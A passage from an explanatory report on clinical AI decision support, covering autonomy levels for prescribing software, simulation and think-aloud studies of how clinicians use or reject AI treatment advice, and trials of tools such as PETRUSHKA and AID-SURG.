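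*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes two ways the software can withhold an estimate. It can ask for more information about the patient, or it can hand the case to a clinician. For example, if a patient choosing between drugs A and B lacks a recent kidney test, the software should request one. But if the patient has a rare disease that the developers excluded, another test won't help, and the clinician should decide without an estimate.

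### From advice to a prepared order

Some software also prepares the prescription. Liu (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The right-hand column applies these levels to drugs A and B.

| Level | Liu's name for it | What the software might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the patient's history and the trial results |
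| A1 | Advisory decision support | Show the risks on each drug, or recommend A |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fill in an order for A, which takes effect once the clinician authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Order A for certain patients, within set limits, without case-by-case approval |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Start, adjust and stop drugs as the patient's condition changes |

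The levels apply to a task in a particular workflow, not to a product. The same risk model could be at A1 in one clinic and at A2 in another that has connected it to the prescribing system.

The step from A1 to A2 changes what the clinician has to do, although it can look minor on the screen. An older ten-level scale, reproduced in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), puts suggesting one option and carrying it out on approval next to each other. A clinician who only receives advice still has to select the drug, dose and duration, and may notice a problem while doing so. With a prepared order, a single click accepts A, while choosing B means cancelling the order and writing another. Prepared orders can also improve safety by preventing slips in entering a dose. None of the experiments described above compared a prepared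 order with a blank one, so they can't show which of these effects is larger.

At A2, Liu requires "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before the order goes out. "Explicit" should mean that the clinician actively approves the order, so closing a window or letting a timer run out would not count. "Case-specific" rules out signing 20 patients' orders with one click. It is harder to tell whether an authorisation is informed, because the system's log records the click but not what the clinician understood.

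For drugs A and B, an informed clinician would need to know at least:

- the drug, dose and duration in the order;
- the risks of stroke and bleeding on both drugs, and the period they cover;
- which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing;
- why the software chose A, including how it weighed a stroke against a bleed.

A hospital could test whether clinicians' approvals are informed by asking a sample of them, just after they sign, what the bleeding risk was on the other drug. If most of them can't say, their signatures are explicit but not informed. The timing of approval also matters. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight is most meaningful before a serious or irreversible action, rather than as a nominal final check.

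Liu's scheme is a proposal without test results. Liu illustrates the reasoning with documented systems and invented scenarios, and calls for independent studies of whether different people assign the same levels, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. Liu also treats greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital could reasonably keep a tool at A1 or A2 permanently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also warns against assuming that more autonomy is better. The American Medical Association released a non-binding framework on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence.

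A level describes who can act, but not how well the person in charge reviews the output. Ziadeh and Knoche found that studies of AI at the same level of the older scale disagreed about whether experts showed automation bias. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* says that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of human review remains meaningful as software gains autonomy.

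### One patient, two workflows

Suppose a patient needs either drug A or drug B. The software shows the usual one-year risks: 2% for stroke and 6% for serious bleeding on A, and 4% and 3% on B. Its developer treated a stroke as three times as bad as a serious bleed, so the software recommends A. But the patient was once in another hospital with a bleeding ulcer. This is missing from the record, and it doubles the true risk of serious bleeding on either drug, to 12% on A and 6% on B. The patient would also consider a stroke only twice as bad as a serious bleed.

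Drug B comes out ahead only when the calculation uses both the true risks and the patient's own weight, at the equivalent of 140 bleeds per 1,000 patients against 160 for drug A. With the true risks and the developer's weight, the drugs tie at 180. With the displayed risks and the patient's weight, A is still ahead, at 100 against 110 for B.

In the first workflow, the record opens with a recommendation and a completed order for A, and the clinician has to type a reason before changing the order. The clinician is running late, sees nothing odd about a 6% risk and signs. Nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to ask about bleeding or the patient's preferences. The error reaches the patient unless the clinician happens to ask or a pharmacist learns of the ulcer.

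In the second workflow, the clinician records a provisional choice and a one-line reason before seeing any risks. To write the reason, the clinician asks the patient about past bleeding and which event they fear more, and learns about the ulcer. The screen then shows the four risks and the inputs, including "previous serious bleed: none recorded". The clinician corrects the entry, discusses the new figures with the patient and fills in a blank order for B.

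Other errors would turn out differently:

| Error | Completed order for A | First judgment, then a blank order |
|---|---|---|
| A's bleeding risk is too low on the screen for every patient | Missed | Missed |
| The clinician wrongly prefers B for a patient who should have A | The recommendation may correct it | The clinician may stick with B |
| The clinician would have entered the wrong dose | Prevented, if the prepared dose is right | Possible |

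The second workflow also fails if the clinician skips the questions and writes "A, usual choice". The software then recommends A as well, and the clinician becomes more confident in the wrong drug. The hospital could make this less likely by replacing the free-text reason with two questions, one about previous serious bleeding and one about whether the patient would rather risk a stroke or a bleed.

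## Simulations and think-aloud studies with working prototypes

The comparison of two workflows for drugs A and B relies on guesses about what a clinician would notice, ask and ignore. Researchers can test such guesses by watching clinicians use a working prototype. In a think-aloud study, clinicians say what they are thinking as they decide, so researchers hear about treatments the clinicians considered and dropped as well as the final choice, which is all that most written-case experiments record. In a physical simulation, clinicians treat a mannequin in a mock ward or hold a team meeting about past patients.

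### Clinicians who took the advice apart

In an early study of this kind, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician using the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system to treat four past patients. The clinicians received no advice for the first patient and a one-line recommendation for the second. For the third, the screen added a chart of the patient features behind the recommendation. For the fourth, it replaced the chart with five ranked treatments and how often earlier clinicians had used each.

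Clinicians rated the advice with the feature chart 0.83 points more useful, on a seven-point scale, than the recommendation alone. The explanations also made them more confident, but not more likely to follow the advice. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool may partly explain the higher ratings.

The clinicians in the recordings used the advice in four ways. Some ignored it throughout, and others relied on at least part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation whole. The rest negotiated, for example by following the advice on fluids and delaying the vasopressor. Agreement with the advice did not always mean that it had influenced the clinician, because for two of the four patients the program recommended the same treatment changes that most senior physicians chose without it.

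### Six teams, 25 fellows and seven displays

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman and colleagues first joined the morning rounds of six intensive-care teams in four hospitals. Clinicians often treated in small steps, giving a little fluid and watching the response before deciding on more. As one put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". The clinicians saw little need for help with the first hours of sepsis, which protocols largely govern. Later decisions, such as how much fluid to give or which support to withdraw first, varied widely between doctors.

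The researchers then recruited 25 clinical fellows, doctors in specialist training who are starting to make treatment decisions independently. In video sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, each fellow planned the next four hours of treatment for four complex cases, drawn from real patient records in a public database. The main options were fluids, vasopressors and diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Each fellow saw a different AI display for each of three patients and no AI for the fourth.

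| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Case features | What was typical and what was unusual about the patient, compared with similar patients |
| Treatment risk | The chance of being given vasopressors after 12 hours |
| Mortality risk | The chance of dying during the hospital stay |
| Interactive treatment risk | The chance of being given vasopressors after 12 hours, under a plan the clinician selects |
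| Interactive mortality risk | The chance of dying during the hospital stay, under a plan the clinician selects |
| Prior clinician actions | How often clinicians had used each treatment in similar patients, without outcomes |
| Treatment recommendation | One recommended plan |

Only the two interactive displays gave treatment-specific risks. The two simpler risk displays gave baseline risks.

### From 100 similar patients to a risk for each plan

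All seven displays used the same model. Sivaraman and colleagues took the records of 30,398 patients, divided into four-hour steps, and used half of them for training. They corrupted parts of these records and trained the model to restore them. To do this well, the model had to learn which measurements, illnesses and treatments tend to occur together. It then represented each patient's condition as a long list of numbers, with similar patients having similar lists.

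As in the experiment with 228 critical care physicians, the program then finds the 100 most similar patients, called the nearest neighbours, and calculates the share who had the outcome under each plan. The figures below are invented.

| Plan for the next four hours | Neighbours who received it | Deaths | Risk on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids, no vasopressor | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Vasopressor, no fluids | 30 | 9 | 30% |
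| Neither | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Diuretics, no vasopressor | 6 | 1 | Withheld |

This method is easier to explain to a clinician than most learned models because each percentage comes from counting real patients. Several fellows preferred such figures to a recommendation, and one called them "true data". But the figures are observational, and "neither" may look safest in this example because doctors withheld treatment from the patients who needed it least.

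The program gives no estimate for a plan that fewer than ten of the 100 neighbours received. Sivaraman and colleagues do not say why they chose ten, but a minimum is reasonable because a single death can change the estimate for a small group substantially. If one of six patients given diuretics had died, a second death would double the displayed risk from 17% to 33%. Even with ten patients, the estimate is very imprecise. If three of them died, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%.

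Some fellows were frustrated that the program often had too little data to give an estimate for the plan they favoured. Missing estimates could also influence the decision. One fellow meant to give a patient no fluids and stop his second vasopressor. The program had too few similar patients to assess this plan, so the fellow tried others and found that predicted survival was better with diuretics. The fellow gave diuretics and kept both vasopressors. The rule had prevented a poor estimate from appearing, but it had also drawn attention to the plans with estimates.

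### What the fellows did with the displays

The patient in that example, whom the researchers called Richard, was a man in his 70s who had been in intensive care for two days. He needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every display that fellows saw for him mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics and nine of those gave them. Of the six fellows who worked without AI, one considered them. A fellow who gave diuretics said that the idea would not necessarily have come up unless Richard's breathing had worsened.

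With so few people, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Some displays also showed better outcomes with diuretics, so the mention alone may not explain the whole difference. The study also cannot establish that diuretics were right for Richard. The doctors who treated him gave no fluids and continued his vasopressors, and the researchers did not score any plan as correct.

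On four occasions, fellows also had second thoughts about a plan after seeing how rarely earlier clinicians had used it. One wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, then noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. A plan can be rare because it is dangerous or because it is new. The records covered patients treated between 2008 and 2019, so a treatment that has become common since then would still look unusual.

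When the display showed no significant difference in risk between plans, some fellows felt reassured. One concluded that any of the vasopressor options would have been fine. But 100 neighbours are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose 10 of 50 patients died on one plan and 17 of 50 died on another. The 14-percentage-point difference is not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from 3 points in favour of the second plan to 31 in favour of the first. "No difference detected among 100 patients" would be more accurate than a message suggesting that the plans are equal.

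Decision support can make clinicians more confident without making their decisions better. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a working tool that charts how a patient's risk changes over time. The 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians in the study felt more confident with the tool and found the work less demanding, but they were about as accurate as without it.

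The fellows were most resistant when a display contradicted basic practice. For two of the patients, called Deborah and Heather, the display made giving neither fluids nor vasopressors look best, and many fellows disagreed. The display may have been wrong, but it led one fellow to diagnose Heather more carefully. While working out why she needed a vasopressor, the fellow came to suspect a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease, which calls for a higher blood pressure.

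Another fellow saw that stopping both treatments had the best predicted outcome and looked for a reason. The fellow decided that propofol, a sedative that can lower blood pressure, might be causing the problem. The fellow gave some fluids anyway and planned to stop treatment if the patient improved. The propofol theory was plausible, but it came from the fellow, not the model. Sivaraman and colleagues report several cases in which fellows responded to a surprising plan by finding new justifications for it and eventually adopting it. A knowledgeable clinician can probably find a reason for almost any plan, so finding a persuasive one is weak evidence that the risk estimate is right.

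Even a plain fact about the patient could change treatment in an unexpected direction. One display flagged Deborah's history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason for caution with fluids. Four of the five fellows who saw it looked into her heart function, decided the old problem had resolved, and felt able to give more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre. The researchers saw no effect from listing the features typical of similar patients, which was the item closest to a standard explanation.

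### Whether a risk display is neutral

The fellows' behaviour makes it hard to fully accept the common argument that showing risks instead of recommendations informs clinicians and leaves the choice to them. The display of earlier clinicians' actions changed some of their plans, even though it contained no risks and no explicit recommendation. In the written-case experiment with 228 critical care physicians, a list of "options to consider" also drew them towards the listed treatments, whether the list was good or poor.

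Designers can sway a decision by choosing which plans to list, which to leave without an estimate, and which differences to highlight. They also choose which outcome to estimate. One fellow thought death was the right outcome for such sick patients, while another cared more about how to get them off vasopressors. A plan might look best on one of these measures but not on the other.

A display with no list of plans also influences clinicians, because it leaves them with whatever comes to mind first. If Richard did need diuretics, the five out of six unaided fellows who never considered them were worse off. One fellow wanted the software to predict the plans a reasonable doctor would consider and delete the rest. That would make the screen quicker to read but could also remove the option the doctor had overlooked.

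Risk displays help oversight by giving clinicians something specific to dispute. A doctor who sees that "neither treatment" has the lowest death rate can ask how ill those patients were, but a doctor who is only told to give neither has no such figure to question. The study cannot establish, however, that risks influence clinicians less than recommendations do. All six fellows who saw the direct recommendation for Richard accepted it, but it was to reduce his second vasopressor, which most fellows favoured anyway. Each display also had only five or six decisions per patient.

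The list of options therefore needs the same scrutiny as the percentages. A hospital could ask specialists to agree on which plans should appear for a given condition, and ask clinicians to name their own plan before they see the list. It would then know which options the software had introduced, and could check whether patients benefited from them.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would stop dangerous AI advice. They placed 38 physicians, one at a time, in a mock intensive-care room in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI system, and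 the physician could revise the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers had invented all the advice and made it unsafe for two of the six patients. In one case, the AI recommended a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, but in about half of those cases they asked for a senior or second opinion. The 92% figure in the study's abstract counts these requests as rejections, which assumes that the colleague would have caught the error. That is a little optimistic, since the senior physicians in the study stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves.

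These physicians were much better at rejecting bad advice than the participants in most written-case experiments, but the errors were also far more obvious. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this could inflate the success rate.

If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, physicians who stopped advice at the same rates would stop about eight of the ten unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with 287 (29%) of the 990 safe ones. Stopping safe advice can do harm when the doctor's own plan is worse. Some of these physicians' plans may have been worse, since their first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

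Physicians who stopped a recommendation were sometimes still influenced by it. Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's doses. The researchers measured how far each physician moved from their first dose towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were further from the physicians' first doses, the same share could mean a larger change. The average change in vasopressor dose was eight times as large after unsafe advice as after safe advice, but the average change in fluids was half as large.

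### Where the physicians looked

The 38 physicians in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. These physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. They did not look significantly more often at the explanations on that screen, which included the five most influential patient features, the predicted change in mortality, and three past cases that had shaped the advice. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often.

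This fits the written-case experiments, where explanations seldom helped clinicians detect errors. The physicians may have recognised an extreme dose without an explanation, and they had studied the chart a few minutes earlier, so they could have compared the advice with what they remembered. Gaze data also can't show what the physicians understood from the things they looked at. Only six of the 19 physicians with usable data were senior, so the result is weak evidence about experienced doctors.

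In the study by Zhu and colleagues, senior clinicians explored the patient's data more actively than juniors and used it to challenge the model's reasoning, while juniors used the tool mainly to organise their own analysis. Showing the data behind an estimate may therefore help most when the clinician already knows enough to question it.

### A nurse who argued for the machine

Each physician in the simulated ward had two cases in which the AI recommended unsafe doses. In one of them, an actor playing a nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's decision about the doses. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe recommendation they had intended to stop. A real nurse whom the physician knew and trusted might be more persuasive than an actor with a script.

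Colleagues could also act as a safeguard. Requests for a senior or second opinion rose from 40% of cases before the doctors saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Across the study, juniors asked in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. The doctors whose doses moved most towards unsafe advice also tended to ask for help. Festor and colleagues suggest that hospitals could restrict some tools to times when a junior doctor can reach a senior. But no senior entered the simulated room, so the study measured only willingness to ask, not the quality of the answer.

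### Doctors who searched for their own dose

In radiotherapy, a higher dose controls more tumours but damages more healthy tissue. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors adjust the dose partway through treatment. Nine doctors assessed eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight doctors assessed nine with liver cancer, making 144 decisions in all. The doctors first chose a dose based on the scans and the treatment plan. A program called ARCliDS then recommended a dose, and the doctors could revise their choice.

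The program also plotted the estimated chance of controlling the tumour against the estimated chance of a complication for a range of doses. Few prototypes in this field provide this much information. Some doctors who disliked the recommended dose used these estimates to choose their own, often to reduce the risk of complications.

Doctors changed 41 of the 72 lung decisions and 34 of the 72 liver decisions, mostly towards the recommended dose. As in the chest-pain study with GPT-4, no group reconsidered its decisions without the AI, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. About three-quarters of the changes for lung patients raised the estimated chances of both tumour control and complications, while about three-quarters of those for liver patients lowered both. The doctors seem to have set different priorities for the two diseases, which a single recommended dose would not have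 shown.

Two doctors never changed a decision about a lung patient. One of them pointed to trials in which higher doses had brought no benefit and found it hard to trust the recommendations. For a liver patient, the same doctor noticed that the estimated chance of tumour control was nearly identical at every dose, and cut the dose from 7 to 4 gray per session, close to the recommended 4.2. This looks like good oversight, because the doctor judged each use of the program on its merits.

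It also shows how a plot can mislead. In the records behind the liver model, treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of 99 patients, so the model had only four failures from which to learn what happens when the dose is too low. Its curve for tumour control was almost flat, and a clinician can't tell from the plot whether the dose makes little difference or the data contain too few failures to show its effect. For the lung patients, some doctors were suspicious because complications barely rose over a wide range of doses and the error bars were small. They could question the curve because they knew roughly what shape it should have. A clinician comparing drugs A and B sees only two points and has no expected shape to check them against.

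The researchers judged the changes by multiplying the estimated chance of tumour control by the estimated chance of avoiding a complication. For the revised decisions, this score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.001 for lung patients and 0.006 for liver patients. These gains are tiny, and the score comes from the same model that gave the advice, though Niraula and colleagues see an overall improvement. Doctors also agreed with one another somewhat more after using the program, but agreement remained low. Greater agreement would be a benefit only if the doses they converged on were better.

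### "But she is bleeding!"

Cancer teams usually decide on treatment together. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 team conferences at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway, using the records of 24 patients who had already had surgery for colorectal cancer. Each hospital held one conference with ordinary notes, one with notes and a model, one with a structured patient summary, and one with the summary and the model. All four teams reviewed every patient, each team using a different format for that patient.

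The model, AID-SURG, estimates the risk of death within a year of planned surgery and sorts patients into four groups, from A (below 1%) to D (above 15%). It is meant to identify patients who need extra preparation before an operation, such as exercise or treatment for anaemia. It does not estimate the risk without surgery, so a team cannot use it alone to decide whether to operate.

One team nearly used the model that way. The patient's tumour bled continuously, so she needed repeated transfusions. The model put her in group D, partly because of her anaemia and poor physical condition, and several team members began to doubt that she should have surgery. Then a surgeon called out, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team changed their view, because removing the tumour would stop the bleeding that was making her so ill.

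The surgeon had made a comparison that was missing from the screen. Anaemia raised the patient's predicted risk after surgery, but leaving the tumour in place would prolong the anaemia. A list of influential features would have shown anaemia as a reason for concern, but not that surgery would treat it. In interviews, some participants asked to see which factors contributed to each patient's risk so they could tell what they might change before an operation.

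The episode is the clearest example in these studies of a team correcting how a model was used. The correction depended on someone being willing to interrupt, and one clinician remarked that decisions could be completely different depending on who attended. Many participants hoped the tool would make discussion more uniform and less emotional, but a chair who kept strictly to the risk groups might discourage the kind of outburst that helped this patient.

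In the paper's patient-by-patient list, the teams chose a different group from the model's in 12 of 48 assessments when they could see its answer and in 7 of 48 when they couldn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the list doesn't exactly match the paper's summary percentages, but it gives no sign that seeing the model's answer made teams more likely to agree with it.

Teams that agreed on a patient's risk still disagreed on treatment. For two of the patients, all four teams chose the same risk group as the model, but two hospitals recommended surgery both times and the other two recommended immunotherapy. The split stayed the same even though the displays changed between the two patients, which suggests that local practice mattered more than the display. A team whose members share the same habits may be good at noticing an odd risk estimate but poor at questioning its usual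 treatment.

### Volunteers, rehearsed cases and no patient at risk

These studies can trace how a decision changes. They recorded a doctor considering diuretics because a screen mentioned them, rejecting a recommendation while moving the dose towards it, and dropping an objection to surgery after a colleague spoke. Written cases could record some of the same final choices but would usually miss the steps that led to them.

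These studies were small, with 16 to 38 clinicians each, because watching one physician for an hour takes far more work than sending out a survey. Those who took part were also unusually willing. In the colorectal study, 24 of 28 participants returned questionnaires and 12 gave interviews, ten of them surgeons. Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who saw less value in the tool may have been less likely to give their views. The researcher who trained the teams and ran the simulations also conducted the interviews, which may have made criticism awkward.

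The way a tool was introduced may have affected how much participants trusted it. Sivaraman and colleagues told the fellows that expert clinicians had validated the model and that its information was generally accurate, though it could make mistakes. The physicians in the London simulation heard that their system had done well on past data but had not yet been tested in practice. That more cautious introduction may have made them more willing to stop its advice.

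Thinking aloud can also change the decision. The fellows had to explain their reasoning as if a trainee were shadowing them, which resembles the workflow in which a clinician gives a reason before seeing the advice. A doctor alone at night might accept the same advice with less thought. The simulated ward had alarms and a nurse but no time pressure and no other patients waiting. As with written cases, the fellows could not see how a patient responded to one decision before making the next.

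Clinicians may also behave differently when a real person will receive the treatment. Niraula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which medical professionals were more conservative with AI in live use than when reviewing past cases. This caution might protect patients from bad advice, but it might also keep them from benefiting from good advice. Regular use could instead make clinicians less cautious. One participant in the colorectal conferences worried that people who work with a system every day would gradually stop questioning it, but no team in that study used the model for more than two meetings.

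## Trials with patients and records of systems in use

A trial is needed to show whether patients do better when their clinicians use a tool that estimates treatment risk, because no patient received a treatment in the simulations. Once a hospital uses a system daily, the records can also show how often clinicians follow its advice and whether anyone still checks that advice.

### 540 adults starting an antidepressant

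Andrea Cipriani of the University of Oxford and his colleagues published the trial of PETRUSHKA in *JAMA* in March 2026. Gratzer (2026) describes the design in a commentary. The researchers recruited 540 adults aged 18 to 74 with major depression at 47 sites, in primary care in Brazil and the UK and in psychiatric care in Canada. They excluded people with treatment-resistant depression. They randomly assigned 271 people to PETRUSHKA and 269 to usual care, in which clinicians relied on their own judgment or on guidelines.

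PETRUSHKA gives side effects a third of the weight in its ranking, and the patient's answers affect only that third. Some of the side-effect predictions are also only loosely tailored to the patient. Ostinelli and colleagues had enough data to model 12 of the 30 side effects from patients' characteristics, and they dropped a model only if its C-index was below 0.55, which is barely better than chance. For the rest, they used summary results from trials.

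The clinician could exclude unsuitable drugs before the tool shortlisted three. The names of these drugs stayed hidden until someone selected one. Ostinelli and colleagues describe the final choice as joint, but according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, the patient selects a drug and can ask the GP for support. The clinician therefore had the firmest control when excluding drugs and when writing the prescription. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* says the tool takes three minutes to use.

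The main results come from HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), and the number of switches comes from Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026).

| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug within 8 weeks, for any reason | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
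| Stopped it because of adverse effects | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) |
| Switched to another antidepressant by 8 weeks | 15 | 27 |
| Average depression score at 24 weeks (0 to 27) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Average anxiety score at 24 weeks (0 to 21) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The adjusted relative risk of stopping the drug was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88), which the University of Oxford describes as "around 40 per cent less likely". About 10 fewer patients in every 100 stopped their drug, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 18. Fewer patients stopping because of adverse effects accounts for about six of those ten, as one would expect from a tool that asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid. Two patients in the PETRUSHKA group had serious adverse events, and the investigators attributed neither event to the tool or the drug.

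Staying on the first drug is a practical but imperfect measure of success. A doctor who quickly replaces a drug that isn't working has done the right thing, but the trial's main outcome counts the patient as having stopped the first drug.

Missing data do little to weaken the main result. The primary analysis left out 30 people from the PETRUSHKA group and 17 from usual care, including 20 who were found to be ineligible. Even if all 30 had stopped their drug and none of the 17 had, the proportion who stopped would have been the same in both groups, at 26%.

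The symptom results are much weaker. At 8 weeks the groups' depression scores did not differ significantly. At 24 weeks the PETRUSHKA group's score was better by 1.92 points after adjustment, but only 129 people in each group supplied a score, about half of those eligible. If unwell patients in the PETRUSHKA group were more likely to skip the questionnaire than unwell patients in usual care, the tool would look better than it is. Patients also rated their own symptoms, knowing whether the tool had helped choose their drug. Assessors who did not know found no significant difference at either point, according to Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026). Cipriani and colleagues list the lack of blinding and the missing data as limitations.

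The benefit appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their drug with the tool and 28% without it. Psychiatrists' patients showed no significant difference. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists know more antidepressants and already tailor their choices. Gregory Simon, who wrote the accompanying editorial, adds that patients who see specialists may be more motivated to continue. Both explanations are reasonable, but the trial had far too few psychiatric patients to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists. Subtracting the primary-care figures from the totals leaves 33 patients, of whom five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it.

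### The prediction, the conversation or the drugs

Patients in the PETRUSHKA group received individual predictions, were asked which side effects mattered to them, discussed three options and knew that software had tailored the choice. Any of these could make someone keep taking an antidepressant through two uncomfortable weeks. In ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani concedes that the trial cannot separate the effect of better matching of drug to patient from that of shared decision-making.

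The drugs also differed between the groups. Psychiatric News reports that 81% of prescriptions in the PETRUSHKA group were for mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. In usual care, 52% were for sertraline, followed by citalopram and fluoxetine. Mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine may suit most people better than sertraline does, in which case a one-line guideline might have achieved some of the benefit without individual prediction. Hiding the drugs' names may also have helped, because nobody could choose a drug out of habit.

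He said that separating these effects would need a much larger study with a different design, such as a factorial trial, in which researchers would assign patients to four groups that receive the predictions, the questions about preferences, both or neither. Suppose that 27% stopped their drug with neither, 24% with the predictions alone, 20% with the questions alone and 17% with both. The questions would account for seven points of the ten-point difference and the predictions for three. The researchers would need about 6,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect.

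The researchers, quoted by Gratzer, said they did not blind the trial because a placebo version of the tool would have given random recommendations and could have harmed people. But a comparison tool could ask the same questions and rank drugs by their average results in trials, ignoring the patient's characteristics. Patients and clinicians would not know which version they had, and any remaining difference would come from the individual predictions.

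The prescribing totals do not show how often people passed over the tool's first choice, or all three of its suggestions. Mirtazapine could have been first on one patient's list and third on another's. The researchers could count these cases, because the software logged how people used it and the trial database recorded each final choice. The count would show whether clinicians and patients treated the ranking as a starting point or simply followed it.

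Cipriani told HCPLive that for family doctors and other non-psychiatrists, using the tool is much better than clinical judgment. That claim is stronger than the trial supports, because clinicians used their judgment in both groups and had the tool in only one. He also warned against trusting "automatically any kind of tool", especially for patients unlike those whose data its predictions are based on.

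### A smaller trial with a stricter comparison

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression Medication Enhancement* (2025) describes a trial of a system that predicts the chance of remission on each antidepressant and combines these predictions with a treatment algorithm. The researchers randomised groups of clinicians instead of patients, so habits learned from the software are less likely to carry over to the comparison group. In the PETRUSHKA trial, the researchers randomised patients, which meant a GP could have treated people in both groups.

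The two groups were also more alike. Clinicians in both had guideline training, and patients in both filled in questionnaires through a portal. The comparison clinicians received the questionnaires but not the software. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew which patients were in which group.

Of the 61 patients in the analysis, 12 of 42 in the software group (28.6%) reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the other group. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if two of the 19 had reached remission. The reported test also treats patients as independent, although patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. Even a larger trial of this kind would not measure the effect of the predictions alone, because they came with the treatment algorithm.

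### Planning care around colorectal surgery

The review *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* describes how a Danish group that includes Ismail Gögenur brought AID-SURG, the model used in the simulated cancer conferences, into routine care at a hospital. The group developed the model with registry data from 18,403 patients, tested it on 806 others and then used it to plan care for 194. Each of the model's four risk groups has its own package of care before, during and after the operation, with more intensive care for higher-risk groups.

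| Outcome | Before, with standard care | After, with risk-based packages |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

About 54 of the 194 patients would have had severe complications at the earlier rate, but 37 did. Readmissions also fell. However, the group compared patients treated at different times, so better surgery, a change in the kinds of patients or closer attention during a new project could explain part of the improvement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also notes that nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the care packages. Complications might have fallen just as far if the hospital had given every patient exercise, nutrition and treatment for anaemia without any model.

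The model does not predict who will benefit from which package, so the plan assumes that high-risk patients have more to gain. If a package prevented a third of complications in everyone, it would spare 15 of every 100 patients whose risk was 45% and only 4 of every 100 whose risk was 12%. But some of the frailest patients may be too ill to exercise, and a high score doesn't show which patients these are.

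A randomised trial now under way addresses the main weakness because it can test the model's contribution separately from that of the care packages. Zealand University Hospital plans to include 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals, according to the trial's registration, *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*. Both groups can receive any of the four packages, which are already standard care at those hospitals, and differ only in how patients are assigned to a package.

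The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Gögenur as saying that planning treatment with the tool could free up about DKK 18,000 (more than $2,500) per patient. The randomised trial is large enough to detect a saving of $94.90. The two sums may not cover the same costs, but the gap suggests that the researchers expect most of the benefit to come from the packages and a little from sorting patients more accurately.

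That saving would come partly from giving some patients less care. The researchers assume that surgeons working without the model place too many patients in the high-risk groups. They hope to spend less without making outcomes worse, but with 600 patients per arm, the trial may not be able to rule out worse outcomes. If 20% of patients in each arm had severe complications, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the trial could miss a rise of three or four points.

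### Who has the last word on the risk group

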